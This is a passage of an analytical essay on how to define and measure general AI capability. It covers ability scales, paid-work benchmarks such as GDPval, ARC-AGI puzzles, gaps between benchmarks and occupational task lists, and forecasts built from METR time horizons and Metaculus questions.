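Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, starts by using a language model to rate what each question requires. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other minds. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The model's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed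 on.

A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the questions used for that estimate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the estimated ability at 4.3. The ability estimate therefore depends much less on the mix of questions than the average score does.

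The scales also helped predict success on individual questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, and did so better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and found that most of the benchmarks required neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds.

The team chose ADeLe's 18 scales in advance, and *ADELE technical blog* argues that this is better than extracting factors from whatever models and benchmarks happen to exist. The scales stay stable when new models appear, but someone has to think of an ability before ADeLe can measure it. The first version covers only text and has no scale for bargaining or for keeping a toddler safe.

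### Most paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who prefer this meaning can argue that an employer needs the work done and has no use for a score in auditory processing. On this view, a system that keeps notes is as good as one that remembers if both get the work done. Paid work is also easier to sample than "general capability", because governments publish lists of occupations and their tasks. A test designer can draw tasks from these lists and report which ones the test leaves out.

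Test designers have begun to shift from knowledge tests toward tests of useful work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in its index that leading models had largely mastered. The replacements include a test of economically useful work.

Two benchmarks based on paid work were released in autumn 2025. OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from occupations in large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

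| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 44 occupations in nine sectors | Freelance projects |
| Number | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations, legal documents | Designs, animations, audio, architectural plans, games |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Success | Work at least as good as the professional's | Work a client would accept in place of the freelancer's |
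| GPT-5's result | 38.8% | 1.7% |

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on GDPval, according to Parsers VC's *Next-Gen AI*. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October, the best system on it was Manus, an AI agent, with 2.5%. Those figures are about a year old, and models have improved greatly since, but the contrast between GPT-5's two results shows how much a score depends on which work is sampled.

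Length alone could explain a gap of this size. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of four independent parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, and GPT-5 had a 38.8% chance of success on each, it would complete all four only 2.3% of the time (0.388⁴). Real projects are more complicated, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but a system that checks its work can recover.

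The two benchmarks also test different kinds of work. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include many products that someone has to watch, hear or inspect from several angles, and language models handle documents more easily than animations or floor plans. GDPval supplies the relevant files and asks for one defined product, so the system does not have to find out what the client wants. A law office might learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio from the Remote Labor Index. A claim about "most economically valuable work" needs evidence from both, and from physical work, which neither includes.

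Hendrycks and colleagues object to the definition itself because economic value can come from something narrow. A smartphone, for example, generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. Requiring success across most occupations answers much of this objection, since no phone can do the work of 44 professions. The definition's emphasis on pay is harder to defend, because the same childcare earns a wage when done for a neighbour but nothing when done for one's own child. If designers weight tasks by current pay, automating a task can also reduce its weight, because people pay less for work that a machine does cheaply.

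### Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. A chess program that has played millions of games may be excellent at chess and unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. In simplified form,

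intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalising is greater when the task differs more from what the system has already met. Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new card game, a skill with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, and both began with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge. A system that needed 0.2 units of experience gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2, while one that needed 1.9 units gets 0.6/(0.1 + 1.9), or 0.3. An ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. Chollet defines these quantities through the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find, so tests of real systems can only approximate them.

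This meaning requires tasks that are new to every system and need only knowledge that nearly everyone has. Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and need no language.

A second, harder version appeared in 2025. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original puzzles and 54.2% on the harder set, where GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6%. By April 2026, IntuitionLabs listed a top score of 97.9% on the harder set. Systems with similar scores differed widely in cost. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle on the harder set, while a cheaper setting of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. Computing cost is different from experience, but both are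 relevant to efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later levels. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a system that wins by trying everything loses credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. If keeping that reasoning counts as part of the system, Astra learns these games about as efficiently as the test can measure.

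The games are still a narrow sample of what people learn. They involve no conversation, physical materials or other people with their own aims. A player learns each game in a single sitting, whereas an apprentice electrician learns over several years, partly by being corrected. Human testing gives a reason to be cautious about such a narrow sample. The general factor from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which also relies on patterns of shapes, agreed less closely with the general factors from other test batteries than those factors did with one another.

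Defenders of ARC-AGI have a good reason for its narrow format. A test in law or cookery would favour systems that had read more about those subjects, and Chollet's definition requires the tester to account for such knowledge. Adding domains would therefore make it harder to tell learning from recall. The narrow format does not fully remove this problem, because a company could create thousands of similar games and train its model on them, giving it far more experience than outsiders could see. When an OpenAI model did well on the original puzzles in 2024, Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI.

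### Whether any finite set of tasks is enough

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE can support claims about specified tasks but not about vision or language understanding in general, because each is a limited collection that particular people put together from particular sources. Raji and colleagues compare these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but Grover, the Sesame Street character, finds a door there marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

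This argument depends on how the tasks are chosen as well as how few there are. A pollster can estimate the opinions of a whole country to within about three percentage points by asking 1,000 randomly chosen people, because the pollster knows who belongs to the population and can give everyone a chance of being chosen. Nobody has a list of all tasks from which to draw a random sample. The argument is therefore strong against unrestricted claims of generality, but much weaker against a claim about a defined set of tasks, such as those in a published list of occupations.

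Reynolds's version of the objection is that the same results can fit both a broad and a narrow description of a model. It draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the belief that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is also grue. The same observations fit both descriptions, but they imply different colors for the first emerald examined after that date.

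A benchmark battery that covers many subjects can give a false impression of breadth. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may be capable only when tasks are short, have a familiar format and do not change while it works on them. Adding chemistry and history tests will not show which is true if the new tasks are also short, familiar and fixed.

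A defender of general claims can reply that all induction works this way. Doctors, engineers and cooks also use observed cases to predict new ones, and someone can always invent a description like "grue" that fits the observations and predicts something absurd. If this were a reason to reject claims about AI, it would also be a reason to doubt ordinary predictions, such as that bread will be nourishing tomorrow.

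This reply succeeds against invented descriptions but not plausible ones. There is no known reason for an emerald's colour to depend on when someone first examines it, but there are good reasons to think a model's success may depend on a task's length or format, as the two batteries of paid work and the different coding benchmarks suggest. Reynolds accepts that evidence can support broader claims, but he objects to treating a larger number of domains as sufficient evidence.

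Tests can separate the rival descriptions if they include tasks on which the descriptions predict different results. Suppose both predict 90% success on short tasks, but on week-long tasks "generally capable" predicts 80% and "capable only on short tasks" predicts 30%. Results from more short tasks would not change the odds between the descriptions. Each independent success on a week-long task would multiply the odds in favour of general capability by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and five successes in a row would multiply them by about 135.

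Reynolds recommends varying the conditions that people suspect matter, sampling the cases they care about, and repeating the tests with new systems, places and periods. He gives the invented example of a law firm that tests an AI research assistant on two kinds of employment question, with 200 requests of each. After lawyers review every memo, serious defects remain in one memo about termination clauses and 18 about notice periods. Describing the assistant as "good at employment law" would hide this difference. The firm has good evidence for using the assistant on termination clauses, with the same review, and against using it on notice periods.

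Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take a much more extreme position in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence operates in an environment that keeps changing in ways past data cannot represent. They also reject benchmark results as evidence of general capability, citing leaked answers and faulty tests. But a system may cope with new conditions even if nothing guarantees that it will, and people also have only the past to learn from. Nor can leaked answers explain the mathematical proofs of 2026, because nobody knew those answers beforehand.

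### One system under each meaning

Suppose a company releases a model for office work. It gets full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains and zero for long-term memory storage. Professionals judge its work at least as good as a human expert's on 85% of a broad sample of seven-hour computer tasks. It can learn unfamiliar games, but needs four times as many actions as people do. Nobody has tested it on work that lasts for weeks or involves clients who change their minds.

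| Meaning of "general" | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of human abilities | 90 points out of 100, no lasting memory | Not general |
| Most paid work done on a computer | Succeeds on 85% of tasks | General |
| Efficient learning | Needs four times as many actions as people | Not general |
| No finite set of tasks is enough | Succeeds on the kinds of task tested | Only narrower claims are justified |

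Some of these verdicts could change without any change in the model. If the evaluators let the model keep notes and it passed the memory tests, it would have 100 points and count as AGI. If the company's customers wanted whole projects with four independent parts, the model's success rate would fall from 85% to about 52%. And if "paid work" included physical jobs, with computer tasks making up 40% of the total, the model could do only 34% of the work.

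More testing could settle whether the model copes with long projects or difficult clients, but not whether notes count as memory or whether slow learning matters in a system that already knows how to do the job. A bright twelve-year-old would do well at learning the games and poorly on seven-hour professional tasks.

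## What the usual task sets leave out

Every benchmark leaves out most of what people do, but this skews the results only when the missing tasks differ from the tested ones. A researcher who estimates unemployment by phoning homes on weekday mornings will overestimate it, because people with jobs are at work. Losing a few random pages of the phone list, by contrast, would hardly change the estimate.

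Benchmarks have both accidental and systematic gaps. The shortage of Go tasks in coding benchmarks looks accidental, since a program can test Go code as easily as Python code and test writers have written fewer Go tasks. A gap is systematic when whatever keeps a task out of benchmarks may also make the task harder for AI. Teaching is a likely example because lessons are expensive to mark, which leads benchmark designers to avoid them and makes it hard for AI companies to train a model on thousands of marked lessons.

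Suppose benchmarks cover 30% of a task universe and a model succeeds on 90% of the tested tasks. If the gaps are accidental, 90% is a reasonable guess for the rest. If they are systematic and the model succeeds on only 40% of the untested tasks, its overall success rate is 55%. Systematic gaps can also make AI look worse than it is, because designers retire tasks that nearly every model can do.

### Benchmarks mapped onto occupations

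O\*NET, a US government database, lists about 900 occupations and nearly 19,000 tasks within them. Researchers can measure what benchmarks leave out by matching benchmark tasks to this list. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks. Three benchmarks supplied about two-thirds of the tasks, so the researchers sampled from the large benchmarks until more examples added little coverage. A language model then matched each example to job families and work activities. In a check of 90 examples, it agreed with two human annotators on about nine in ten matches.

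Programming dominated the benchmarks, although computer and mathematical jobs make up only 7.6% of American employment. Much of the neglected work also happens on a computer:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The need for physical work cannot explain these low shares, which Wang and colleagues attribute to convenience. They say designers prefer tasks they can describe briefly and check easily. Management has vague goals, and its decisions may take months to show results, so benchmarks probably leave it out systematically.

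They also found that benchmarks concentrate on two of O\*NET's 41 work activities, getting information and working with computers, and they stress how little employment these two represent. That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the two activities account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by importance, and two average activities would together account for 4.9%. The more serious problem is that benchmarks give little attention to the other activities, especially those that involve dealing with people, which matter in most jobs.

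The company Mercor published a second map, *A benchmark map of the US economy*, in October 2026. According to the map, 29 benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The company sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits if customers believe that existing benchmarks have large gaps.

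In these counts, a task is covered if a language model links at least five benchmark prompts to it, and an occupation is covered if at least one of its tasks is. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers. With four prompts for each task, 88 in total, lawyers would count as uncovered, but five prompts about drafting contracts and nothing else would be enough to count them as covered.

The rule is therefore strict about which tasks count as covered but lenient about which occupations do. The 208 covered occupations average 4.4 covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. Requiring several prompts per task is sensible because one prompt is poor evidence about a whole task, but the choice of five as the minimum, rather than three or ten, is arbitrary.

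The choice of denominator matters at least as much. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept only tasks that people do on a computer more than once a month, which reduced the list from 18,796 tasks to 2,131. Mercor's 924 covered tasks are 5% of the full list but could be up to 43% of the shorter one, depending on how many of them are on it. The lower figure suits a claim about work in general, and the higher one suits a claim about office software.

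Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage. It also left out saturated benchmarks and those made up only of questions, and it limited the number per job family. Another likely error would overstate coverage. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that studies of chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. A language model that tags benchmark prompts could make the same mistake, counting one test of summarising as coverage for dozens of jobs. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, though Wang and colleagues, who had no commercial interest in the result, found a similar imbalance with an earlier version of the method.

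Some of the gaps in Mercor's map look accidental. Among tasks equally exposed to AI, benchmarks more often cover those in occupations with a larger total wage bill. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but include hardly any done by legal secretaries and court clerks. A secretary's letter is probably no harder to mark than a lawyer's contract, so test designers could fill this gap if they thought it worth the money.

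### Tasks missing from the official list

O\*NET also has gaps. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, point out that the government updates it infrequently and relies on small survey samples. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) set out to build fuller lists by asking workers what they do. An automated system interviewed 132 workers in six occupations, then combined their 2,726 reports into 202 task statements, which another 318 workers rated for relevance and importance (Nordqvist 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*).

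Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET, which had only 118 entries for these occupations, and 58 refined an existing entry. When the Stanford researchers checked both lists against reports from other workers, O\*NET covered 79% of the reported tasks and TaskNet covered 89%. Many of the new tasks must be uncommon or narrow, because coverage rose by much less than the number of tasks did.

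Neither O\*NET nor TaskNet is complete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that TaskNet matched only 75% of the O\*NET entries, which leaves about 30 that the interviews did not produce. Some of the added tasks are new kinds of work. Mercor attributes five to the spread of AI, including designing prompts and reviewing AI-written legal material, and a benchmark that perfectly sampled last year's list would miss them.

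Both lists describe paid occupations. O\*NET includes a nursery worker's day but not a parent's day with the same child, so covering the whole list would still leave out a large part of what people do.

### The main omissions

Physical work is the most obvious omission. A plumber replacing a corroded valve has to feel how much force the thread will take. Among the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues mapped, the closest is BEHAVIOR-1K, in which a simulated robot does household activities. Simulation makes attempts quick and safe, but programmers have to anticipate details such as how a pipe might rust. Tests on real robots are slow, and failed attempts break things. The same problems limit how much a robot can practise, so benchmarks systematically miss skills that are also hard to train. The gap matters less for advice, since a model could help the plumber diagnose a leak from a photograph.

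In a live conversation, the other person reacts to what is said. A housing officer, for example, may have to persuade an angry tenant who is three months behind on rent to agree to a repayment plan. The nearest test on the same list is Sotopia, in which AI systems play characters with private goals and try to reach an agreement or keep a friendship. Designers can run thousands of these conversations because a language model plays the other character. But that character is not at risk of losing a home, and it will not return a month later after breaking the agreement. Testing with real tenants would be more realistic, but it would be expensive, and it would be unfair to the tenants if the system handled the conversation badly.

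Other work lasts for weeks while its goals change. A manager might spend six weeks moving a clinic to a new building, while the builder falls behind and the doctors decide they need another treatment room. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index partly fit this description, but they take days on average, and the client finishes the brief before work starts. A realistic test of the clinic's move would take six weeks per attempt, and the model's developer might release a new one before the test ended. Training on such tasks would also be slow, because each attempt would take as long as thousands of attempts at mathematics problems.

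Tacit local knowledge is what people in one place know but have never written down. A school secretary knows which grandparent to ring when a child is ill, and that the heating engineer answers the phone only before eight. Public benchmarks cannot easily test this knowledge because writing it into the instructions removes the difficulty. Foody argues that "the clearest picture of that work lives inside enterprises", which gives companies a reason to build private tests but also promotes Mercor's business. The gap is systematic because models cannot learn unwritten facts from text. A model with access to the school's messages might still pick them up within a few weeks, as a new secretary would.

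A public benchmark can test whether a system notices problems that nobody has mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has 50 sets of messy tax records with incomplete instructions. In one case, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit, but it failed to warn her that she would lose the exemption if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Surge AI also sells training data and has an interest in showing such failures, but the example is a good one because the agent would have received full marks on an exam question about the two dates.

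Tasks that require judgement are hard to score when there is no agreed answer, even if the work is short. Good designers will disagree, for example, about which of two posters is better for a town's summer festival. *DesignTaste* (2026) compares designs that models produce from a brief with award-winning human work, and scores them on five stated dimensions. Readers can see which qualities the score rewards, but not whether those are the right ones, and a designer who breaks a rule on purpose may lose points. An older method for judging creativity, which *DesignTaste* traces to the psychologist Teresa Amabile, relies on independent judgements by people who know the field. Disagreements among these judges would be useful information, but the averages on a leaderboard usually hide them.

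Less-resourced languages are missing for a simpler reason. They have little digital text, which makes it harder both to train a model and to write a test, so the gap is systematic. Belebele, published by Meta researchers in 2023, is one of the broadest tests, with the same 900 reading questions in 122 language variants. Because the questions match, a lower score in Hausa than in English does not come from harder content. But the test covers reading, whereas a nurse in northern Nigeria may need to tell a worried parent in Hausa when a feverish baby should go to hospital. This may also be one of the easier gaps to close, because skills that a model learned in English can carry over once it knows the language.

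### Deciding which problem to work on

Most benchmarks give the AI a problem that someone has already chosen. In research, a doctoral student with three years of funding can waste all three by choosing a poor question, however well the student works. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice in four fields of computer science. They gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026.

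The agents' proposals reached 18% of the human level for matching the ideas in those papers. The human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match one another, is itself only about 11% to 14% on the benchmark's scale. The agents often found the same problems as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

Matching other researchers is a questionable measure of good judgment, because the best idea of the year may be one nobody else had. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate the models' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The comparison still favours people, who could read one another's work during 2026. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result is a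 poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

### How TasteVal tested part of research taste

An ability that the usual task sets leave out can be added if someone finds a way to score it. For example, researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two of these.

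One benchmark consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result. This separates the choice of experiment from programming skill, which other benchmarks already measure. Each run has 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline.

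The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The comparison was strict because it set a model's typical run against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

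The experts were still better at some things. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Neither side showed much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions, and neither these nor the human submissions contained a component that was new to the literature.

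TasteVal's designers chose its tasks because they are unusually easy to score. A model can normally find out within minutes how good its latest attempt is, but researchers working on a new problem often can't. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks to see how much this feedback mattered. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Part of the drop may also have come from comparing the models with experts who had seen their scores, since hiding the scoring method would have slowed people too.

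TasteVal fills a gap in the usual task sets, and its result is a reason not to assume that AI lacks an ability just because no benchmark covers it. TasteVal still leaves out choosing the problem, which is the hardest part to score.

### Ability that the format hides

A test can include a task and still give a false picture of people's ability to do it. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods at street markets in Recife, Brazil. The researchers acted as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. The children answered 98% of these questions correctly. Later they gave each child a formal test of similar problems with the same numbers. The children solved 74% of the problems that came with a short story and 37% of those given as arithmetic alone.

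A 12-year-old sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each. When asked the price of four, the child started from 105, the price of three, then added 30 and 5 to reach 140. In a formal test, the same child multiplied 35 by 4 using the school method, added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote 200.

An examiner who saw only the written test would have concluded that the child could not multiply 35 by 4, while a customer would have concluded that the child could, and might wrongly have expected the child to do well at school arithmetic. Five children are too few to estimate the effect in general, but each child served as their own comparison, so differences in ability between children cannot explain it.

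Test formats can also hide AI abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. The first benchmark for an omitted task is likely to have similar problems. A model may do badly in a simulated rent negotiation because it negotiates poorly, or because the software ends the conversation after ten messages without warning. The designers could find out which by changing the interface while keeping the tenant's situation the same.

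### Whether the tested abilities are enough

Defenders of the usual benchmarks can reply that a task the benchmarks leave out may rely only on abilities they already test. Relocating a clinic and releasing a new version of a program both involve tracking deadlines, noticing conflicts and writing clear messages. A model that has shown these abilities in software may not need a separate test for clinics.

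Different occupations share many activities, so benchmarks can cover most work activities while leaving out many occupations. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) but 35 of 41 work activities (85.4%). *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) relies on this overlap to choose a small set of tasks that represents skills from many computer-based occupations. But an activity counts as covered if the benchmarks include even one example of it. Handling a scripted customer complaint and talking with a frightened patient can both count as dealing with people, though someone who does the first well may do the second badly.

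People also use AI for a much wider range of work than benchmarks cover. In a representative US survey, Bick and colleagues found use across many occupations and tasks, although in most occupations fewer than half of workers had adopted it. This suggests that the tested abilities are useful outside the tested domains, but a worker may use AI for the easy part of a task and do the rest alone.

TasteVal offers a more direct check because it tests an ability that few earlier benchmarks isolated. The Epoch Capabilities Index tracked this ability well. Models with higher scores on the index also had higher compute multipliers, and since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points. But both measures rise over time, and AI research is close to the programming and mathematics that already dominate the index. The transfer studies have the same limitation, since they rarely tested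 tasks far removed from computer work.

Stronger evidence that existing benchmarks predict performance in the domains they leave out would need a new test of something very different, such as negotiation with real people, and models that developers had not trained for it. Researchers could split the test in half and compare models released within a few months of each other. If existing benchmarks predicted scores on one half about as well as the other half did, the new test would add little information about which model is better.

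Even then, the models might all be much worse at negotiation than at the tested tasks. For example, three models might match professionals on 70%, 80% and 90% of programming tasks but on only 20%, 30% and 40% of negotiations. Their programming scores would correctly predict how they rank at negotiation, but a housing office that used those scores to decide whether to replace its staff would badly overestimate the models. The reply therefore also requires evidence that models which match professionals on the usual tasks come about as close to matching them on the omitted ones. The cheapest way to look for this evidence would be to test tasks that were omitted by accident, such as writing Go programs or legal secretaries' letters, but success on these would reveal little about tasks that benchmarks exclude because they are slow or expensive to judge.

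## How the choice of domains changes forecasts

A forecaster predicting when AI could run a housing office has to rely on tasks that someone has already chosen to test. Those tasks can define the event being forecast, such as a system passing a given list of tests, or they can supply the trend, as when the forecaster extrapolates from past programming results.

### An event defined by four tests

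Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put a question of the first kind to users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. One system has to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person by typed conversation, at the standard of a chatbot contest's Loebner Silver Prize;
- Winograd sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system has to work out what "it" refers to;
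- the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, with a score at or above the 75th percentile of students;
- *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, in which the system has to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

When a trader opened the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast on a related Metaculus question was 18 October 2025. The median had moved to 2 May 2027 by July 2025 and to 17 October 2027 by the end of that October, two years later than the first forecast, despite rapid progress in the meantime. Forecasters were also very unsure of the date. In August 2025 the middle half of the distribution of forecasts ran from January 2026 to June 2030.

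AI has essentially met the mathematical requirement, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics up to calculus in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The formal condition is harder to confirm because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders cannot check for a model trained on much of the internet. Winograd sentences also stopped being a serious obstacle for leading models some time ago.

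That leaves the conversation and the game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the conversation the hardest part because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. One trader bet against the event because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single system must do everything. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that strong models can now learn unfamiliar games, but the benchmark's games do not require quick reactions.

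Since one system has to pass every test, the date depends on the slowest domain. If AI met the four standards in 2022, 2023, 2026 and 2028, the event would happen in 2028. Replacing SAT mathematics with a much harder test that AI passed in 2026 would not change that date, but dropping the last test would move it to 2026. In a capability index, by contrast, a high mathematics score can make up for a low score elsewhere.

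Metaculus also has a stricter question about "general AI", which requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and to have general robotic abilities. At the end of October 2025, when the forecast for the weaker question was October 2027, Anthony's page showed a median of June 2033 for the stricter one. About as many people had answered each question, and many of them were probably the same people, so most of the gap of more than five and a half years must come from the difference in requirements. By March 2026 the stricter forecast had moved to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

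A critic of the weaker question argues in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* that a company could train one model specifically for the mathematics, the sentences and the game, and that it would pass those tests without being general in any useful sense. A system that could do most office jobs might also fail the tests because it reacts too slowly to play an Atari game. The question gives a reasonable forecast of when a system will pass its four tests, but people who quote it as a date for general AI are also assuming that passing those tests amounts to general AI.

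### Turning task lengths into a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

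success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *k* is 0.6. It should complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks that take people about 24 minutes or less, so an employer could not rely on it for four-hour jobs. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

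Plotting the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates gives a doubling time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR enlarged its set of tasks, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

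Nearly all the tasks behind these figures come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The sample also has few tasks in the range that matters most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 tasks fell in that range.

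In 2026 models began to exceed the range that the tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could establish only that this model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

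METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed an expansion of the task set to include much longer and more open-ended work. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

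### How far measurement errors move the date

METR's human completion times are rough, especially for long tasks, where it often has to estimate them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

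An error of a factor of 2.3 is tolerable in a forecast. It equals 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months it moves a predicted date by about five months. The forecast could be further off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, which would distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this bias.

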